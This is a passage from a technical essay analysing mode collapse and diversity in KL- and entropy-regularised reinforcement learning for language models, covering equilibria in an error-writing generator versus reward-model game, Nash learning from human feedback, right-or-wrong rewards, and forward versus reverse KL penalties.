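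Full support does little to prevent this. Juneja and colleagues trained for 5,000 steps with a batch size of 4, and half of the reward model's examples were correct steps from the dataset. If each training step uses one batch, the reward model is trained on at most about 10,000 errors. An error that the generator produces once in a million attempts is in its support, but has only about a 1% chance of appearing in that training data.

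### Each policy is a Gibbs response to the other

A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of policies in which neither player can do better by changing only its own. When the reward model's policy is fixed, each step $a$ that the generator could write has an expected payoff $V_G(a)$. For a wrong step, this is the probability that the reward model accepts it, and for a correct step it is −1. The generator then faces a single-policy problem, and its unique best policy is the Gibbs optimum for a KL penalty and an entropy bonus together, with $V_G$ as the reward. If the generator's reference has full support, so does this policy. The same argument applies to the reward model when the generator's policy is fixed. At an equilibrium both policies are best responses, so both have full support. This holds at every equilibrium, whether or not the players' interests are opposed.

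This argument assumes that an equilibrium exists. Juneja and colleagues prove existence with Glicksberg's theorem, checking that the policy sets are convex and compact and that the payoffs are continuous. Because the regularised payoffs are not linear in the policies, the proof also requires each player's payoff to be concave in its own policy. Regularisation guarantees this too, so the existence result holds.

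Economists studied such equilibria long before anyone applied them to language models. In *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) modelled players who choose better actions more often but don't always choose the best one, and expect their opponents to do the same. A quantal response equilibrium is a pair of such policies, each a noisy response to the other. In the *logit* version, the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its expected payoff divided by a noise level. This is the Gibbs formula with an entropy bonus and no KL penalty, with $c$ as the noise level. They introduced the noise to fit experimental data, whereas here the developer chooses it. *Multi-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Networked Separable Interactions* (2023) states that a quantal response equilibrium of a finite game is a Nash equilibrium of the same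 game with entropy-regularised payoffs.

*Approximating Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games via Stochastic Optimization* (2023) uses entropy bonuses to find logit equilibria, in which every action has positive probability, because its method has trouble with equilibria in which some actions have probability zero. But McKelvey and Palfrey also proved that as the noise goes to zero, logit equilibria approach Nash equilibria of the original game, which can be deterministic. A sequence of full-support equilibria can therefore get arbitrarily close to complete collapse, as a single policy can when $\beta$ shrinks.

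### Learning from preferences as a game

The regularised game has also become a way of training language models on human preferences. Ordinary RLHF gives each output its own score, which forces preferences into a single ranking. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, instead train a model to predict $P(y \succ y')$, the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers $y$ to $y'$. They then look for a policy whose outputs no other policy can beat on average. This makes training a game between two policies, with the regularised payoff

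$$P(\pi\succ\pi') - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

for the player that chooses $\pi$. The other player's payoff is one minus this, so the game is constant-sum. By the argument above, the equilibrium policy is proportional to $\pi_0(y)\exp(P(y\succ\pi)/\beta)$, and it has full support whenever the reference does. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) calls it a quantal response equilibrium, which extends the term to games with a KL penalty.

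An equilibrium of this kind can be diverse even without regularisation. Munos and colleagues give an example with three outputs and three types of people. Each type has one firm preference and is indifferent between the other pairs: type 1 prefers $y_2$ to $y_1$, type 2 prefers $y_1$ to $y_3$, and type 3 prefers $y_3$ to $y_2$. In a population with roughly equal numbers of each type, the preferences form a cycle, so each output loses to one of the others. If type 1 makes up 30.3% of the population and the others 34.8% each, the unregularised equilibrium gives the three outputs probabilities of 0.348, 0.348 and 0.303. A policy that maximises a fitted reward always outputs $y_1$, because its reward is slightly higher.

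This comparison leaves out the KL penalty in RLHF. With a uniform reference and $\beta = 0.1$, the RLHF optimum would give the three outputs probabilities of about 0.44, 0.24 and 0.32, so regularisation alone would prevent most of the collapse in this example. The result also depends on the preferences forming a cycle. If most people prefer one output to each of the others, the unregularised equilibrium always produces that output, and any diversity must come from the penalty.

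### Why separate concavity does not give one equilibrium

Juneja and colleagues argue for uniqueness as follows. Regularisation makes each player's payoff strongly concave in its own policy while the opponent stays fixed. From this they infer that the game as a whole is *strongly monotone*. Let $F$ collect the slopes of both players' payoffs, with the signs reversed. Strong monotonicity means that for any two pairs of policies $x$ and $y$,

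$$\langle F(x)-F(y),\,x-y\rangle \;\ge\; \mu\,\|x-y\|^2$$

for some fixed $\mu > 0$. A game with this property has only one equilibrium. However, the left-hand side also depends on how each player's slope changes when the opponent moves, and separate concavity tells us nothing about that.

A game with two actions shows how the inference fails. Two players each choose A or B. Both earn 1 if they match and 0 if they don't, and each also has an entropy bonus with weight $c$. If the opponent chooses A with probability $q$, the best response is to choose A with probability

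$$p = \sigma\!\Big(\frac{2q-1}{c}\Big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model. Each player's payoff is strongly concave in its own policy for every $c > 0$, which is all that Juneja and colleagues' inference requires.

At an equilibrium both players choose A with the same probability $x$, which solves $x = \sigma((2x-1)/c)$. One solution is always $x = 0.5$, where the response curve has slope $1/(2c)$. When $c$ is below 0.5, this slope exceeds 1 and the curve crosses the diagonal at two more points. The table compares this game with a constant-sum version, in which one player earns 1 for matching and the other earns 1 for differing.

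| Entropy weight $c$ | Probability of A when both want to match | Probability of A when one wants to differ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.145, 0.5 or 0.855 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.046, 0.5 or 0.954 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.007, 0.5 or 0.993 | 0.5 |

Every equilibrium in the table has full support. But at $c = 0.2$, two of the three equilibria in the matching game are nearly collapsed, with both players choosing the same action more than 99% of the time. Under Juneja and colleagues' corollary on avoiding mode collapse, these equilibria still count as successes.

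The nearly collapsed equilibria are also better for both players. At $c = 0.2$ each player scores about 0.994 there, including the entropy bonus, compared with 0.639 at the even split. They are also easier to reach than the even split. Suppose one player starts by choosing A with probability 0.51, and the players then take turns making their best response, with the entropy bonus included at every move. The successive probabilities of choosing A are 0.525, 0.562, 0.651, 0.818, 0.960 and 0.990, so a slight initial preference grows into near-collapse within six moves.

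The matching game is a *potential game*, a class that *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Methods for Potential Games* (2022) studies with entropy regularisation. When a player changes its policy, its payoff changes by the same amount as a shared function, which here is the probability of matching plus $c$ times the sum of the two entropies. This function is concave in each player's policy separately, but if $c$ is below 0.5, it has two peaks when both policies vary together, and the even split lies in the dip between them.

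### When regularisation does give one equilibrium

Munos and colleagues prove that their game has a unique equilibrium, using a condition that J. B. Rosen published in 1965. The condition requires the left-hand side of the monotonicity inequality, which combines both players' slopes, to be positive for any two different pairs of policies. At a full-support equilibrium, neither player can gain from a small change in any direction, so the left-hand side would be zero for two different equilibria, which the condition rules out.

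In the preference game, the terms that involve both players cancel because the two preferences in any comparison sum to one. This leaves only the KL terms, which are positive for any $\beta > 0$. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) likewise notes that a two-player zero-sum game with entropy regularisation has a unique quantal response equilibrium. In the matching game, the terms do not cancel. Each player becomes more inclined towards A when the other does, and regularisation has to outweigh this effect.

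For general-sum games with two players, we can work out how much regularisation is enough. Let $M(a,b)$ be the sum of the players' payoffs when one chooses $a$ and the other $b$. The game has a unique equilibrium if

$$\beta + c \;>\; \tfrac14\big(\max M - \min M\big).$$

This follows from Rosen's condition and Pinsker's inequality, which bounds KL divergence from below by a squared distance. In a constant-sum game the right-hand side is zero, so any positive weight suffices. In the matching game $M$ is 0 or 2, so the condition is $c > 0.5$, and the earlier calculation shows it cannot be weakened. *Sharp Spectral Thresholds for Logit Fixed Points* (2026) develops such tests for logit equilibria in general, based on the spectrum of the interaction between choices.

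Juneja and colleagues' setup, treated as a simple matrix game, has payoff sums between −2 and 1, so this condition would require a total weight above 0.75. Their two coefficients add up to 0.02. In a matching game with a uniform reference, that total would allow equilibria in which one action has a probability of about $2\times10^{-22}$.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Juneja and colleagues' game turns out to have a unique equilibrium for a different reason. Suppose the reward model could set its verdict on each step independently. Their training loss averages the reward model's penalty over the sampled steps, so the best verdict on a given step depends on whether the step is wrong, and not on how often the generator writes it. The reward model therefore has one best policy whatever the generator does, and the generator has one Gibbs response to it. (If the penalty used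 fixed weights for the steps instead, the equilibrium would still be unique. The players' interests are opposed on wrong steps, and the verdict on a correct step does not affect the generator's payoff.)

In this idealised game, the generator does not collapse. With coefficients of 0.01 and an initial model that is equally likely to accept or reject a step, the reward model accepts a wrong step with a probability of about $4\times10^{-44}$. The generator therefore gains almost nothing by preferring one wrong step to another, and it spreads its probability over wrong steps in proportion to $\sqrt{\pi_{G,0}}$. This diversity depends on the reward model detecting every kind of error equally well.

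A real reward model generalises from limited examples, so it will accept some errors more often than others. Suppose it accepts one wrong step 30% of the time and another 20% of the time, and the reference gives the two steps equal probability. The Gibbs response produces the first error about 150 times as often as the second. Further training may then teach the reward model to reject the first error, which would shift the generator towards others. This could produce a broad mix of errors or a succession of narrow ones, depending on training, and the equilibrium theorem does not show which will occur.

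*SPC* (Self-Play Critic) describes a similar system with payoffs closer to a constant-sum game. A "sneaky generator" also writes errors for a critic to find, and the winner of each round receives a positive reward and the loser a negative one. If the two rewards are equal in size, the payoffs always sum to zero, and adding a KL penalty or entropy bonus of any positive strength for each player would give the game a unique equilibrium.

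### How quickly the players converge

Juneja and colleagues also claim *linear convergence*, meaning that the distance to the equilibrium shrinks by at least a constant factor at each step. They use optimistic gradient descent-ascent, which adjusts each step using the previous gradient to reduce cycling between the two learners. Their proof relies on known results for games that are strongly monotone and have *Lipschitz* gradients, meaning that the gradients change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the policies.

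Besides the gap over strong monotonicity, the convergence theorem's Lipschitz assumption fails for this regulariser. The slope of the KL and entropy terms contains $(\beta+c)\log\pi(a)$, whose derivative, $(\beta+c)/\pi(a)$, grows without bound as $\pi(a)$ approaches zero. The infinite slope that guarantees full support therefore also violates the Lipschitz assumption.

We could repair the proof by considering only policies whose probabilities stay above some minimum, but the guarantee would then be very weak. If the minimum is one in a million and $\beta + c = 0.02$, the Lipschitz constant $L$ is at least 20,000. Juneja and colleagues require a learning rate of at most $\mu/L^2$, which is about $5\times10^{-11}$ if $\mu$ is 0.02. The guaranteed progress per step would be roughly one part in a trillion. Complete reasoning steps often have probabilities far below one in a million, which makes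 the guarantee even weaker.

Juneja and colleagues cite Munos and colleagues as having shown that regularisation leads to linear convergence. The main theorem in that paper gives a slower rate. It concerns an algorithm called Nash-MD, in which the current policy plays against a mixture of itself and the reference, and it guarantees that after $T$ steps

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_T) \le \frac{8}{\beta^2(T+1)}.$$

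Halving this bound takes twice as many steps, whereas under linear convergence each halving takes about the same number of additional steps. At $\beta = 0.01$, reducing the bound to 0.1 takes about 800,000 steps. Munos and colleagues mention other algorithms that converge exponentially in some games, so a faster rate is possible in principle. They also warn that ordinary self-play may oscillate around an equilibrium without settling.

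Both convergence theorems concern updates to the probabilities themselves, but training a language model updates its weights. Juneja and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the existence of an equilibrium does not imply that any one set of weights achieves it or that gradient training will find it, and they do not claim to find it themselves. The footnote describes what they trained more accurately than their introduction, where they claim "provable linear-rate convergence to a Nash Equilibrium".

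### What the experiments measured

Juneja and colleagues tested the trained reward model by using it to guide other language models through mathematics problems. Averaged over five benchmarks and four solver models, accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher than with the strongest baseline reward model. The largest gain was 5.3 points, on a benchmark unlike the training data. These gains are evidence that the generator produced useful errors, but solver accuracy does not measure how varied those errors were.

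Juneja and colleagues come closest to testing regularisation in an experiment that removes components of their method, using a 20-billion-parameter solver. Average accuracy fell from 85.2% to 80.9% without the entropy term, to 79.2% without the optimistic optimiser, and to 78.4% with both removed. The entropy term could have helped by keeping the generator more varied. But it also steadies training and keeps the reward model from becoming overconfident, and they interpret the result as evidence of stability. They do not report a run without the KL penalty.

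Juneja and colleagues did not measure the generator's diversity, either by sampling many rewrites of the same step and counting the kinds of error or by tracking the generator's entropy during training. The die problem shows only that the errors changed over time, since it gives one example from each stage. A generator that made a single kind of error at each stage could have produced the same examples. To prevent the reward model from forgetting earlier errors, they also trained it on errors from past versions of the generator. The reward model's training data could therefore have been varied even if the generator produced few kinds of error at any given moment.

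The oracle also limits the variety of errors. It tests whether a rewritten step is wrong only after the step passes several filters. The step must be between half and twice as long as the original, and the edit distance, which measures how many characters have changed, must be at most 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. These filters keep the errors plausible, but they also exclude any error that requires rewriting most of the step.

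The reward model's failures are the best hint of which errors the generator left out. The reward model repeatedly accepted steps that applied a theorem without checking its conditions. In one case, a solver applied the alternating series test to a series whose sign does not change with every term. In another, it applied Jensen's inequality outside the range where the function is concave. Juneja and colleagues suspect that the generator has difficulty producing such errors, perhaps because the underlying model is too small. They also found that enlarging the generator improved accuracy more than enlarging the reward model did, and suggest that a larger generator produces a wider range of errors. If they are right, errors of this kind were rare or missing in training, even though the generator, as a softmax policy, gave every one of them a probability above zero.

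## How much diversity the optimum keeps

The full-support theorem guarantees that probabilities at the optimum are above zero, but it does not distinguish a probability of one in a billion from one in $10^{43}$. The Gibbs formula gives the exact size of every probability, so we can use it to calculate how much diversity the optimal policy keeps, whether or not training ever reaches that policy.

### Comparing two outputs

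Write the Gibbs formula for two outputs and divide one by the other. The normaliser $Z$ cancels, and taking logarithms leaves

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log\frac{\pi_0(y_1)}{\pi_0(y_2)} + \frac{R(y_1)-R(y_2)}{\beta}.$$

GX-Chen and colleagues base most of their argument on this ratio. The reference sets the initial odds between two outputs, and the reward multiplies those odds by the exponential of the reward gap divided by $\beta$. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so a value of $\beta$ means little until we know the scale of the rewards.

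Suppose two outputs are equally likely under the reference and their rewards differ by 0.1. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimum makes the better one 2.7 times as likely as the other. At $\beta = 0.01$, the factor is about 22,000. At $\beta = 0.001$, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a commonly used value, it is $e^{100}$, or about $2.7\times10^{43}$. The policy would still have full support, but a billion samples a second since the Big Bang, fewer than $10^{27}$ in total, would almost certainly not include the worse output.

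This matters most in RLHF, where a learned reward model can give two equally good answers slightly different scores. The formula magnifies noise in the scores as much as it magnifies real differences in quality. At $\beta = 0.001$, if one good summary scores 0.90 and another scores 0.80, the optimal policy effectively never produces the second.

GX-Chen and colleagues note that entropy regularisation has the same problem. When the objective includes both the KL and entropy terms, the reward gap is divided by $\beta + c$. In the error-writing game of Juneja and colleagues, $\beta + c = 0.02$, so the payoffs alone can shift the odds between two rewritten steps by a factor of $e^{100}$. The corollary on avoiding mode collapse would still hold.

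If two outputs earn the same reward, the reward term cancels out of their odds, which stay the same as under the reference. On the prime-number prompt, "13" is four times as likely as "19" under the reference, and remains so whether $\beta$ is 10 or 0.0001. Lowering $\beta$ therefore never makes a rare right answer more likely relative to a common one. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a form of collapse by design, since a policy that splits its probability 99.9% to 0.1% between two right answers does not meet their definition of multimodal. But the optimum inherits this concentration from the reference rather than creating it.

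When the rewards and the reference probabilities both differ, the two terms can pull in opposite directions. They cancel at exactly one value of the regularisation strength,

$$\beta = \frac{R(y_2)-R(y_1)}{\log\pi_0(y_1)-\log\pi_0(y_2)}.$$

GX-Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two good modes. An output in the common mode has reward 0.75 and log-probability −4.05 under the reference, while an output in the rare mode has reward 1 and log-probability −5.95. The optimum favours the rare output only when the KL coefficient is below 0.25/1.90, or about 0.132. The next table gives the odds on either side of that value.

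| $\beta$ | Odds of the rare, better output against the common one |
|---|---|
| Reference alone | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.15 | 0.79 |
| 0.132 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 |
| 0.05 | 22 |
| 0.01 | $1.1\times10^{10}$ |

The odds stay within a factor of two only while $\beta$ is between about 0.10 and 0.21. With three good modes, there may be no $\beta$ that balances them all, because each pair flips at its own value. GX-Chen and colleagues describe $\beta$ as a knob for choosing between likely outputs with lower rewards and unlikely outputs with higher ones. A developer who lowers $\beta$ to find new answers may only replace one dominant mode with another.

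### Why right-or-wrong rewards lead to the filtered model

With rewards of 0 and 1, the optimum is simple enough to write out in full. Let $p$ be the probability that the reference answers correctly. Dymetman shows that the optimum answers correctly with probability

$$\mu = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{(1-p) + p\,e^{1/\beta}}.$$

All correct answers have the same reward, so their odds relative to each other are the same as in the reference, and the same is true of wrong answers. The optimum is therefore a mixture that samples from the filtered model (the reference conditioned on being correct) with probability $\mu$, and otherwise from the reference conditioned on being wrong. Only $\mu$ depends on $\beta$.

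As $\beta$ falls to zero, $e^{1/\beta}$ grows without limit, so $\mu$ approaches 1 and the optimum approaches the filtered model. The total variation distance between the two policies, meaning the largest gap between the probabilities they give to the same event, is exactly $1-\mu$. On the prime-number prompt this distance is 0.033 at $\beta = 0.5$ and about 0.00001 at $\beta = 0.1$. Among the right answers alone, the optimum's proportions match the filtered model's at every $\beta$.

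The $\beta$ needed for a given accuracy depends on how hard the prompt is. Dymetman calculates that an optimum that is right 90% of the time needs $\beta = 0.23$ if the reference is right 10% of the time, and $\beta = 0.45$ if it is right half the time. A training run usually applies one $\beta$ to many prompts. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimum solves a problem 99.6% of the time if the reference solves it 1% of the time, but only about 2% of the time if the reference solves it once in a million attempts.

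So the optimum keeps the reference model's variety among correct solutions and adds none. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 correct solutions the reference model gives to a geometry problem use coordinates, and the other uses a classical construction. After perfect training, one in every 1,000 correct solutions would still use the construction.

No right answer becomes less likely, however, because the probability of each one is multiplied by $\mu/p$, which is at least 1. At the exact optimum, pass@k (the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct) is therefore at least as high on each prompt as under the reference, for any $k$ and any $\beta$. Dymetman cites several studies in which pass@k for large $k$ fell after RLVR, sometimes below that of the base model. The Gibbs optimum cannot explain a drop below the base model on the training prompts, so the explanation must involve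 the limits of the model or the way it was trained.

Entropy is a poor measure of how much diversity the optimum keeps. On the prime-number prompt, it falls from 1.471 under the reference to 1.213 under the filtered model, although the filtered model loses only the wrong answer "15". Entropy can also rise after filtering. If the reference gives a wrong answer 90% of the time and ten right answers 1% of the time each, its entropy is 0.56. The filtered model gives the ten right answers equally often, so its entropy is 2.30.

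In RLVR, the optimum keeps the reference's diversity among correct answers only if they all earn the same reward. Dymetman extends the limit as $\beta \to 0$ to any bounded reward whose maximum some output attains, and shows that the optimum approaches the reference conditioned on the highest-reward outputs. If a learned reward model gives its top score to a single output, the limiting policy produces only that output. Adding a small bonus for some correct answers to a right-or-wrong reward also breaks the tie. For example, at $\beta = 0.001$, a bonus of 0.01 for short solutions multiplies the odds of a short solution relative to an equally correct long one by about 22,000.

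### How far a probability can rise or fall

For rewards in general, we can still bound how far the optimum moves from the reference. The Gibbs formula multiplies each reference probability by $e^{R(y)/\beta}/Z$. Since $Z$ is the average of $e^{R/\beta}$ under the reference, it lies between the smallest and largest values of that exponential. Therefore

$$e^{-\Delta/\beta} \;\le\; \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)} \;\le\; e^{\Delta/\beta},$$

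where $\Delta$ is the highest reward minus the lowest. The same bounds hold for a whole mode, because they hold for every output in it.

*Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (Liu, 2026) states the upper bound for text generation, credits it to Foster and colleagues, and points out that the argument fails when the environment itself involves chance. In such an environment, a policy may raise the probability of an unlikely action because that action usually leads to a reward. If the action happens to lead to a bad state instead, the policy can raise the probability of a second unlikely action that recovers from it. Each step can multiply the probability by nearly $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, so the whole sequence can exceed the bound. When a model writes text without outside input, its own sampling is the only source of chance, so the bound holds.

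We can restate the upper bound in terms of *min-entropy*, the negative logarithm of the largest probability. Min-entropy is zero for a policy that always gives the same output, and never larger than ordinary entropy. If no probability rises by more than a factor of $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, min-entropy falls by at most $\Delta/\beta$.

If each token in a 200-token answer has a probability of about 0.6 given the ones before it, the whole answer has a probability of roughly $e^{-100}$. With $\Delta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the optimum can raise this to at most $e^{-90}$, so it cannot collapse onto a single answer if every answer starts with a probability of roughly $e^{-100}$ or less.

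The optimal policy can still collapse onto a single mode. The bound allows a mode's probability to grow by a factor of up to 22,000, but a mode with a reference probability of 0.05 needs only a factor of 20 to reach a probability of 1. If this mode earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0, the optimal policy gives it 99.9% of the probability. The policy could still word its answer in a huge number of ways, but nearly all of its answers would mean the same thing.

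At $\beta = 0.001$, a string's probability can grow by a factor of up to $e^{1000}$, or about $10^{434}$, so a 200-token string could take all of the probability. A chain of reasoning thousands of tokens long, with a probability of $e^{-5000}$, still could not become the only output. This limit does little to preserve diversity, because any answer or method that anyone has ever seen the reference produce could also take all of the probability.

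Another bound doesn't involve $\beta$ at all. Let $S$ be the set of outputs whose reward is at least $R(y)$. Those outputs alone contribute at least $\pi_0(S)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$ to $Z$, which gives

$$\pi^*(y) \le \frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi_0(S)}.$$

If at least one in ten of the reference model's samples score as well as $y$ or better, the probability of $y$ can rise at most tenfold, however weak the penalty. For right-or-wrong rewards, $S$ contains all the right answers, so no output's probability rises by more than a factor of $1/p$, where $p$ is the reference model's probability of answering correctly. A model that is already right half the time can at most double the probability of any answer. But if a reward model gives one output a higher reward than all others, $S$ contains only that output, and the bound on its probability is 1, so the bound doesn't rule out collapse onto that output.

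### What the penalty costs in reward

A larger $\beta$ gives a stronger guarantee but a lower expected reward. To see how much lower, let $B$ be the set of outputs with the highest reward, and compare the optimum with the reference conditioned on $B$. Dymetman shows that this conditioned policy has a KL divergence of $\log(1/\pi_0(B))$ from the reference, so its score is the maximum reward minus $\beta\log(1/\pi_0(B))$. The optimum scores at least as high, and its expected reward is at least as high as its score. Its expected reward therefore falls short of the maximum by at most

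$$\beta\log\frac{1}{\pi_0(B)}.$$

On the prime-number prompt with $\beta = 0.5$, this bound is 0.112 and the actual shortfall is 0.033.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that $\beta$ has to be of order $\varepsilon$ to come within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum reward. This is true when other outputs score almost as well as the best. Suppose the best output has reward 1 and a reference probability of 0.01, and every other output has reward 0.98. To get within 0.01 of the maximum, the optimum has to produce the best output half the time, which requires $\beta$ to be about 0.004. With that $\beta$, if two outputs were equally likely under the reference but their rewards differed by 0.1, the optimum would favour the better one by about ten billion to one.

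The requirement is much looser with right-or-wrong rewards. On the prime-number prompt, the optimal policy is right 99% of the time at $\beta = 0.31$ and 99.99% of the time at $\beta = 0.13$, so cutting $\beta$ by a little more than half reduces the error rate a hundredfold. Developers who use a checker therefore have less reason to choose a very small $\beta$ than developers who use a graded reward, and choosing one is less risky for them, at least at the optimum.

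Huang and colleagues measure a policy's *coverage* by averaging, over prompts, the reciprocal of its probability of giving a best response, so larger values are worse. The best outputs never lose probability at the exact optimum, because $Z$ is at most $\exp(r_{\max}/\beta)$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest reward. Coverage at the optimum is therefore never worse than under the reference. Like pass@k, coverage does not measure what happens to the other good answers when the reward is graded.

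By the same calculation, a policy that follows the reference but only produces outputs from mode $M$ has a KL penalty of $\beta\log(1/\pi_0(M))$. For a mode with a reference probability of 0.05, the KL divergence is only about 3.0. At $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty is 0.3, which may be enough to prevent collapse when collapsing gains little reward. At $\beta = 0.001$ it is 0.003. The penalty is much larger for collapsing onto one exact wording than onto one idea, because a single wording is extremely unlikely under the reference and an idea often isn't.

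The objective scores varied right answers higher than a single repeated one, but this advantage also shrinks as $\beta$ does. Dymetman's proof implies that any other policy that is always right scores below the filtered model by $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the filtered model. For the policy that always outputs "13", the gap is 0.07 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 0.0007 at $\beta = 0.001$.

### Penalising forward KL instead

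Forward KL has a reputation for preserving variety, since it becomes infinite when a policy drops an output that the reference produces. If we replace the usual penalty with $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\|\pi)$, the optimum is no longer a Gibbs distribution. Setting the derivative for each output equal to a common constant $\Lambda$ gives

$$R(y) + \beta\,\frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi(y)} = \Lambda, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_0(y)}{\Lambda - R(y)}.$$

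The constant $\Lambda$ must exceed the highest reward and make the probabilities sum to one. Frankston and Howard (2026), in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*, explain why exactly one such constant exists. As $\Lambda$ increases from the highest reward, the sum falls from infinity towards zero, so it equals one at exactly one value of $\Lambda$.

This formula first drew attention in game-playing programs. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, showed that AlphaZero, a program that searches ahead through possible moves, divides its search among moves in approximately these proportions. (They call this direction of KL "reversed", the opposite of the usage here.) They also proved that $\Lambda$ is at most the highest reward plus $\beta$. At that value every denominator is at least $\beta$, so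 the probabilities sum to at most one, and a larger $\Lambda$ would only make them smaller. It follows that $\Lambda - R(y)$ is at most $\Delta + \beta$, and that

$$\pi(y) \ge \frac{\beta}{\Delta+\beta}\,\pi_0(y).$$

The next table compares this guarantee with the one for reverse KL when the reward range is 1.

| $\beta$ | Share of its reference probability that each output keeps, reverse KL | The same, forward KL |
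|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | at least 0.135 | at least 0.333 |
| 0.1 | at least $4.5\times10^{-5}$ | at least 0.091 |
| 0.01 | at least $3.7\times10^{-44}$ | at least 0.0099 |
| 0.001 | at least $5\times10^{-435}$ | at least 0.0010 |

Frankston and Howard give an example with two moves, worth 2 and −3, that are equally likely under the reference. With a penalty weight of about 0.045, the worse move keeps a probability of 0.00445. Reverse KL at the same strength would reduce that probability to about $3\times10^{-49}$.

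Forward KL can leave more probability on lower-reward outputs than reverse KL does, but the policy can still be very unbalanced. Suppose the only two outputs are equally likely under the reference and have rewards of 1 and 0.9. At $\beta = 0.001$, forward KL gives odds of about 200 to 1 in favour of the first, while reverse KL gives $2.7\times10^{43}$ to 1. Under forward KL, 1,000 samples would probably include the second output a few times, but the first would still have 99.5% of the probability. If two outputs have equal rewards, forward KL, like reverse KL, leaves their odds exactly as they were in the reference. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) argues in its published version that both directions of KL lead to collapse by design.

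The floor also applies to wrong answers. On the prime-number prompt at $\beta = 0.1$, the forward-KL optimum outputs "15" about 1.8% of the time, compared with about 0.001% for reverse KL. But its expected reward is always less than $\beta$ below the highest reward, even if the best outputs are extremely rare under the reference. Multiplying the formula by $\Lambda - R(y)$ and summing over outputs shows that the expected reward is exactly $\Lambda - \beta$, and $\Lambda$ is above the highest reward. Reverse KL does not guarantee this bound when the best outputs are rare.

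Forward KL puts no useful upper limit on how far one probability can rise. Suppose one string has a reference probability of $e^{-100}$ and a reward of 1, and every other output has a reward of 0. At $\beta = 0.1$, reverse KL keeps this string's probability at about $e^{-90}$. Forward KL raises it to about 90%, so a user would see the same string nine times out of ten, even though every other output keeps roughly a tenth of its reference probability, as the floor guarantees.

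Forward KL can even favour outputs that the reference never produces, since they add nothing to the penalty. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this happens only when such an output has a higher reward than anything the reference produces. The truncated reference from earlier gives "13", "17" and "15" probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and gives "19" zero. If "19" has the same reward as the other right answers, it stays at zero. If its reward is 1.2 and $\beta = 0.1$, the forward-KL optimum gives it about 60%. A garbled string would get the same probability if a faulty reward model scored it at 1.2.

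## When the model cannot represent the optimum

With right-or-wrong rewards, the Gibbs optimum keeps all of the reference's variety among correct answers. But that optimum is the best of all possible distributions, and a language model can produce only some of them. The model computes every probability from one set of weights, so raising the probability of one output usually changes the probabilities of others. The *policy class* is the set of distributions that some setting of the weights can produce. If the Gibbs optimum $\pi^*$ lies outside this class, training can at best find the highest-scoring distribution within it.

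That member has the smallest reverse KL divergence from $\pi^*$ of any in the class, by the identity behind the full-support theorem. Mathematicians call it a *projection* of $\pi^*$ onto the class. *Entropy-Reservoir Bregman Projection* (2025) describes how Soft Actor-Critic, a standard algorithm for tasks such as robot control, makes a projection of this kind an explicit step of training.

If the policy class contains $\pi^*$, minimising any of the divergences gives $\pi^*$, because they are all zero there. If it doesn't, the best policy in the class can depend strongly on which divergence we minimise, as Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023) explain in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*.

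### Fitting one peak to two

Suppose the target is an equal mixture of two bell curves, centred at −3 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 1. The policy can only be a single bell curve. The table compares two candidate policies.

| Candidate | Reverse KL from the target | Forward KL from the target |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow: centre 3, standard deviation 1 | 0.69 | 8.3 |
| Wide: centre 0, standard deviation 3.2 | 0.94 | 0.46 |

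Reverse KL is lower for the narrow curve, which misses half of the target. This measure averages over what the fitted curve produces, and everything the narrow curve produces is plausible under the target. Missing the other peak adds only $\log 2$, or 0.69. Forward KL is much lower for the wide curve, which covers both peaks but puts a quarter of its probability between −1 and 1, where the target puts about 2%. If the peaks were two correct answers and the gap between them were nonsense, the narrow curve would always give the same answer and the wide one would often give nonsense.

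Because of examples like this, people often describe reverse KL as "mode-seeking" and forward KL as "mass-covering". *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) applies the idea to RLVR, arguing that existing methods are susceptible to mode collapse because they minimise reverse KL.

GX-Chen and colleagues reply that this intuition depends on the model class being too restrictive. When they fitted a single bell curve to a two-peaked target, they got the usual contrast between the two directions of KL. When they replaced the bell curve with a categorical distribution, which has a separate adjustable probability for each outcome, minimising either direction recovered both peaks. They conclude that we should look for the cause of collapse in the target distribution rather than in the direction of the KL.

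Their reply is correct for a model class that contains the target distribution or comes close to it. They count foundation models as flexible in this sense, but their simple demonstrations gave each of 100 outcomes its own adjustable logit. A language model has vastly more possible outputs than weights, so it cannot adjust each output's probability separately.

### Why a small β can favour narrow policies

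Dymetman argues that restricted classes turn a harmless target into a collapsed policy. Let $\mu$ be a policy's *validity*, the probability that its output passes the checker. With right-or-wrong rewards, the difference in score between two policies $\pi'$ and $\pi$ is

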